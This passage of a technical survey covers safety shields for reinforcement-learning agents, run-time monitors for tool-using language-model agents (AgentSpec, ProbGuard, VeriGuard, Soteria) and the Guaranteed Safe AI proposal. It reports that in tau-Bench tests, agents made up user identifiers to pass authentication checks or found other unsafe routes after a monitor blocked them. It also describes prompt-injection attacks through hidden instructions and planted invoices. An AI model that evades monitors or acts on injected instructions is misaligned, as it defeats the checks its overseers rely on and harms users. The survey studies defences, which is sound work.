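Zhu and colleagues' guard needs little computation because it only predicts the next state and evaluates a polynomial. Other shields need far more. The one used in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) checks 1,000 logical formulas at every step. In Particle World, a simple navigation task, it made the agent 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions.

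Corsi and colleagues therefore verify the network itself, region by region, and switch the shield off wherever the proof succeeds. They do not extract a program. Before deployment, their method works as follows:

1. A sampling program splits the input space into regions that seem safe and regions where it has found, or suspects, unsafe actions.
2. Marabou, a network verifier, checks every region that seems safe. If it finds an unsafe input, the region counts as unsafe.
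3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average in Particle World. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which causes unnecessary shield calls but does not weaken the guarantee.

A further step can turn the unsafe regions into a compact logical formula, but it slowed the system slightly, so Corsi and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. At run time, the agent looks up whether its current input lies in an unsafe region and calls the shield only if it does. The table shows the results for five networks per task:

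| Task | Steps with the shield on | Running time with a permanent shield | Running time with the selective shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times normal | 13–22 times normal |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times normal | 1.5–3.6 times normal |

In Particle World, the method avoided about 65 per cent of shield calls on average. In Mapless Navigation, where a robot finds its way using only local sensors, the reduction varied widely between networks. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification for this task to save time, so its results are based on sampling and carry only a probabilistic guarantee.

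In Particle World, verifying each network took between one and a half and just over two hours on a cluster with 160 processors, and retraining a network means verifying it again. The verification was still worthwhile because it found unsafe inputs for all five networks, even though they were the best of more than 250 and none of them collided in 100 test runs.

### Shields stored as small decision trees

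A decision tree can also represent the shield instead of the policy. The network still chooses the actions, and the tree only has to record which ones the shield allows.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, do this for continuous systems. Their tool divides the state space into a fine grid, solves the safety game on it, and stores the allowed actions for each cell. A second program then merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger rectangles, which become the leaves of a decision tree. Unlike a tree that imitates a network, this one gives exactly the same answers as the original:

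| Task | Cells in the grid | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 |

A good choice of variables can reduce the size further. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity, a grid of 1,300 cells was enough, and merging left 79 regions.

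The small tree reproduces any errors in the grid. The tool finds which cells an action can lead to by simulating the system from a few points in each cell, so it can miss a rare outcome, and the resulting shields are not proven safe. Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield in 10,000 runs and saw no failures, so with 99 per cent confidence, at most about 0.05 per cent of runs would fail.

Nearly 3,000 regions may fit on a small processor, but they are too many for a person to read. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain that shields are harder to summarise than ordinary policies because they can allow any combination of actions in a state. Their method splits the explanation into several trees. The top tree classifies states as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. If a car is four metres behind an obstacle, the state is classified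 as critical because the distance is between three and ten metres. A second tree, built on request, shows that the shield allows only braking because the distance is below five metres. A third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would hit the obstacle within the next two steps even if it then braked. Rieder and colleagues report that these trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield.

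### Small invariants, unsuitable templates and a shared model

A program guard works well only if the solver finds a large invariant, so the designer has to choose a polynomial degree that allows one. Zhu and colleagues compared degrees 2, 4 and 8 on three tasks. With degree 2, the solver found no invariant for the pendulum or the self-driving car within two hours. Raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by 24 per cent on the pendulum. On the self-driving car it reduced them by only 4 per cent, while the extra running time rose from 7 to 27 per cent. These tests had far more interventions than the main experiment. On the pendulum with degree 4, for example, there were 40,542 instead of 65, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

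The solver could not handle degree-8 polynomials for the platoon of eight cars. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients with two variables and 4,845 with the platoon's 16. At degree 8, the platoon would need 735,471 coefficients. The method did handle an 18-variable system with degree 4, whereas grid-based reachability can manage only about four variables. However, 16 of the 18 variables belonged to a filter that smooths the signal.

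The program template can also be too simple. With a tighter limit on the pendulum's angle, Zhu and colleagues needed three linear formulas to cover the starting states. If no formula of the chosen form is safe near some starting state, the method keeps halving the radius and may never stop.

The most serious weakness is that the program's proof and the guard's prediction rely on the same model, so an error that misleads the guard can also invalidate the proof for the backup program. Suppose a pipe in the water tank bursts, so the tank loses two litres per step with the inlet closed and one with it open. At 3.5 litres, the network chooses to close the inlet. The model predicts a level of at least 2.5, which is inside the invariant, so the guard allows the action. The level falls to 1.5 instead. The program then opens the inlet, but the level still falls to 0.5, which is below the limit.

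Smaller errors can matter too. Zhu and colleagues replace the continuous equations with steps of 0.01 seconds and simplify some terms, without adding a margin for the resulting error. Their proof allows for random disturbances, but the guard printed in their paper predicts only one next state. To preserve the guarantee, it would have to check every state a disturbance could lead to, as REVEL does. Anderson and colleagues also enclose nonlinear terms between linear upper and lower bounds, so their model includes the true motion if the equations are right. But they build this model by hand and keep it fixed throughout training, so REVEL cannot correct the model when measurements contradict it.

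## Language-model agents and proposals for guaranteed safe AI

In a language-model agent, a large language model selects actions by generating tool calls, such as `transfer(to, amount)`, alongside ordinary text. A program runs each call and adds the result to the model's input. Developers train these models to predict text and then, in part, by reinforcement learning. The agent therefore has a policy, but most of what is needed to prove properties of that policy is missing.

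A drone on a map has four actions and can only end up in certain cells. Nobody can list everything that might happen after a language-model agent sends an email, or count the actions available to an agent with a tool that runs Python code. Attackers can also write part of the agent's input. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that instructions hidden in an incoming message or on a website can lead an agent to make tool calls that look ordinary individually but together do harm.

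The properties are also hard to write down. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses three examples:

- The agent never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- The total it transfers to any one recipient in a day never exceeds a cap.
- After the user revokes access, it sends nothing more.

The last two rules require only a simple memory. If the cap is 1,000 and the agent has already sent 800 to one recipient, a monitor can block a further 300, but it will not detect money sent to a second account of the same person. The first rule requires a program that recognises personal data in free text. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a certified guarantee of this kind assumes that the program's answer is correct, so it does not cover personal data the program misses.

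### Rules on tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for rules that a program checks while the agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a planned bank transfer, and the check is a list of conditions, such as "the recipient is not a family member". If all the conditions hold, the program enforces the rule by stopping the agent, asking the user, running a preset action, or telling the language model to reconsider.

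Wang and colleagues tested the rules by giving a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent refused or failed to act on many of them, but it tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs (79 per cent). The reported figure of over 90 per cent apparently leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault that the instruction asked for. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

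In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule, which lets the agent pour liquids only into objects on a list, covered 96 dangerous scenarios. Checking a rule took about one to three milliseconds, while a typical run of the agent took many seconds.

People wrote these rules from the descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules handle dangers that nobody has described. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did worse. In the household setting, they missed 29 per cent of the dangerous cases. One rule failed to flag the danger of putting a kettle full of wine on the stove, and another banned all pouring, even to water plants.

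If every tool call passes through the checking program, the only guarantee is that no call matching a rule runs without triggering that rule's response. For example, a check that searches code for the delete command `rm` will miss a Python program that deletes the same folder with `shutil.rmtree`. If the response is to let the language model reconsider, the guarantee does not cover what the model does next.

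### Predicting violations from past runs

A rule that reacts only to the current call can act too late. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to the front door to fetch a parcel are each harmless, but doing one after the other can be dangerous.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, estimates such risks from recorded runs. The designer chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as "is the stove on?" and "is the robot in the kitchen?", and the combined answers form a state. The program counts how often one state follows another and builds a Markov chain from the counts. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability of this transition is about 17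 per cent.

The program adds one imaginary observation of every transition that the designer considers possible, so that it doesn't treat rare events as impossible. If the robot left a state ten times and three next states are possible, a next state that it never reached from there gets a probability of 1/13, about 8 per cent. A model checker then computes the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability is below a threshold, the program stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

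With an agent based on the small model GPT-4o mini, the household tests gave these results:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting was safe mainly because it stopped the agent before it could do much. Warnings left the agent far more useful, but about one run in seven was still unsafe.

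Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method on a self-driving system without a language model, where it warned of a collision up to 38.7 seconds ahead. That figure comes from a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful to a car.

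The method has a PAC guarantee, but the experiments did not meet its conditions. Each chain was based on 30 runs, whereas estimating the household agent's risk to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence would have taken between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even with enough runs, the guarantee holds only if the chosen questions capture everything that affects what happens next.

This chain also differs from the model behind a probabilistic shield because it describes the agent and its surroundings together. It does not represent actions separately, so it cannot show which alternative would be safer. When the developer replaces the language model with a newer one, the agent behaves differently and someone has to record new runs.

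### Proving the checking code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply formal proof to the program that checks the agent's actions:

1. A language model reads a request in plain English, such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". It writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with formal conditions that the function must meet.
2. The system looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading itself.
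3. It tests the function and has the language model correct any errors.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that whenever the function's inputs meet the stated preconditions, its output meets the postconditions. If the proof fails, the language model revises the code or the conditions.

At run time, the function checks every action before the agent takes it. On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, an undefended agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash was successfully attacked 51.9 per cent of the time on average. With VeriGuard, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 63.3 per cent of its tasks, compared with 42.1 per cent without a defence.

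The proof contributed little to this result. Miculicich and colleagues found that a language model that only checked each action against the request also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40.2 per cent of its tasks. When they added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. A proof can still rule out errors in the function that no benchmark attack triggers.

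The larger gap is between the agent and the function, which needs definite inputs, such as a list of recipients. A language model extracts these from the agent's text. The extraction tool's instructions give an example text, an email to one address and to a person called "Dona Jhonson". The sample answer lists "dona@example.com" as the second recipient, though that address does not appear in the text. If the real address belongs to another company, even a perfectly verified function would approve the email. A language model also writes the conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is meaningful only if the user confirms that these conditions express the request.

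### What happens after a block

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that run-time monitors currently offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated improvement, but that their guarantees cover only one step or a few. It also describes a "verifier tax". On τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, language models made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe way to proceed after a monitor had blocked the direct one. A drone cannot get around a shield like this, because the shield's model includes all the drone's actions.

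*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking forbidden tool calls with simple fixed checks before each call can raise an agent's success rate. Some forbidden calls change a record without producing an error, after which the agent can no longer complete the task. For instance, an agent that cancels the wrong booking may not be able to restore it.

In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a structured plan and verify it against the specification before the first tool call. While the agent works, the plan limits what it may do and shows it how to continue when an action is blocked. Across several benchmarks, agents never violated the specification and completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best earlier methods. This addresses the problem of agents left with no permitted way forward, but someone must still write a specification that covers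 the real dangers.

Rules about several tool calls need more expressive languages. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses a temporal logic that can relate the data in different calls and the times between them. For example, a rule could forbid payments to any account number that first appeared in an incoming email. But such rules depend on the record of the run, and an attacker can add data to that record. If the rule makes an exception for account numbers that appear on an invoice, the attacker can send an invoice with their own account number on it.

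### Model-checking a language model's decisions

For small tasks with a known model, a program can compute exactly how safe a language model's decisions are. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC, the tool that builds a Markov chain from a policy's answers, to do this. In each state s, the policy is

π(s) = O(f(I(s))),

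where I turns the state into a written prompt, f is the language model, and O reads an action from its answer. The rest works as it does for a neural network: COOL-MC builds the chain, and Storm computes the probability of a violation.

One task was Frozen Lake, this time with 16 cells. The prompt contains the rules, the locations of the four holes, the agent's current position and an instruction to answer with one word, such as "LEFT". The agent moves as intended only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In another task, a taxi has to avoid running out of fuel. Gross and colleagues found that the open-source language models they tested generally did worse than policies trained by deep reinforcement learning.

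The result holds for the language model with one wording of the prompt, one way of reading the answers and a fixed random seed. A different wording gives a different policy, which needs its own check. The method also assumes that the action depends only on the current state. A tool-using agent bases its decisions on everything in its context, so each possible context would be a separate state. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible contexts of only 100 tokens.

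### Why extraction does not scale to these agents

Policy extraction faces the same difficulty. A decision tree needs a few meaningful features, and nobody knows a short list of features that determines the right reply to an arbitrary email. VIPER computes its weights by comparing the best action with the worst, so it needs a finite list of actions with a value for each. It also has to run poor early copies of the policy many times in a simulator, and no simulator reproduces the web and the people who use it. A tree small enough to verify would not handle the range of tasks that makes a language model useful.

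For a narrow task, however, the language model can produce a simple policy instead of acting itself. For example, it can write the weights of a small network, which Storm then checks. Size is still a limit. In Gross's experiments, 40 of the 95 answers had the wrong shape, mostly because the language model wrote the wrong number of rows in a matrix. A program caught these errors before the model checker ran.

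### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a general framework for giving advanced AI systems guarantees of this kind. It asks for three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- **A safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
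- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may establish a bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

These play the same roles as the model, property and proof behind a drone's shield, but for systems whose actions may affect whole economies. The framework does not require anyone to understand the AI system's internal workings. The system could propose a plan or a controller together with a proof, and a small, trusted program would check the proof before the plan or controller was used. As with learned certificates for neural policies, the system that finds the proof need not be trustworthy.

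Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first two components. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most important threats are too complex to model. Proving that a new molecule will harm nobody, for example, would require a model of the human body that biology cannot provide. An AI system that searches for plans may also choose ones that exploit an error in the model, because the error makes them look better than they are.

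Writing the specification is a separate problem, because "Do not harm people" is not a mathematical statement and a list of forbidden outcomes omits whatever its writers did not foresee. A perfect world model would not solve this, since it predicts outcomes but does not determine which are acceptable.

Supporters of the framework reply that the world model need not be complete. It can be conservative, allowing for a range of possible outcomes where knowledge is lacking. The first specifications can cover narrow tasks with familiar safety limits. An electricity grid, for example, has known equations and fixed limits on voltage and load. AI systems could also help write models, specifications and proofs, which people would then review. During operation, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with measurements and hand over to a backup controller when they disagree.

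These replies are convincing for power grids but much less so for an assistant with access to email and the web. A conservative model of how people might respond to a message would have to allow almost anything, so the verifier could approve almost no messages. AI help makes models easier to write, but people still have to judge whether a very large model omits something important. Like other run-time checks of a model, the monitor may detect the model's error only after the harm is done.

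In 2024, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed to put these ideas into practice. Its central aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses a world model and proofs to limit the risks of other AI systems in a particular area of use. The programme planned research on the mathematical tools, AI systems that can use them, and safety-critical applications. Each application would have its own model and specification, so the programme did not need a model of the whole world. A gatekeeper's guarantees for an AI system used on an electricity grid would therefore not cover that system's actions elsewhere.
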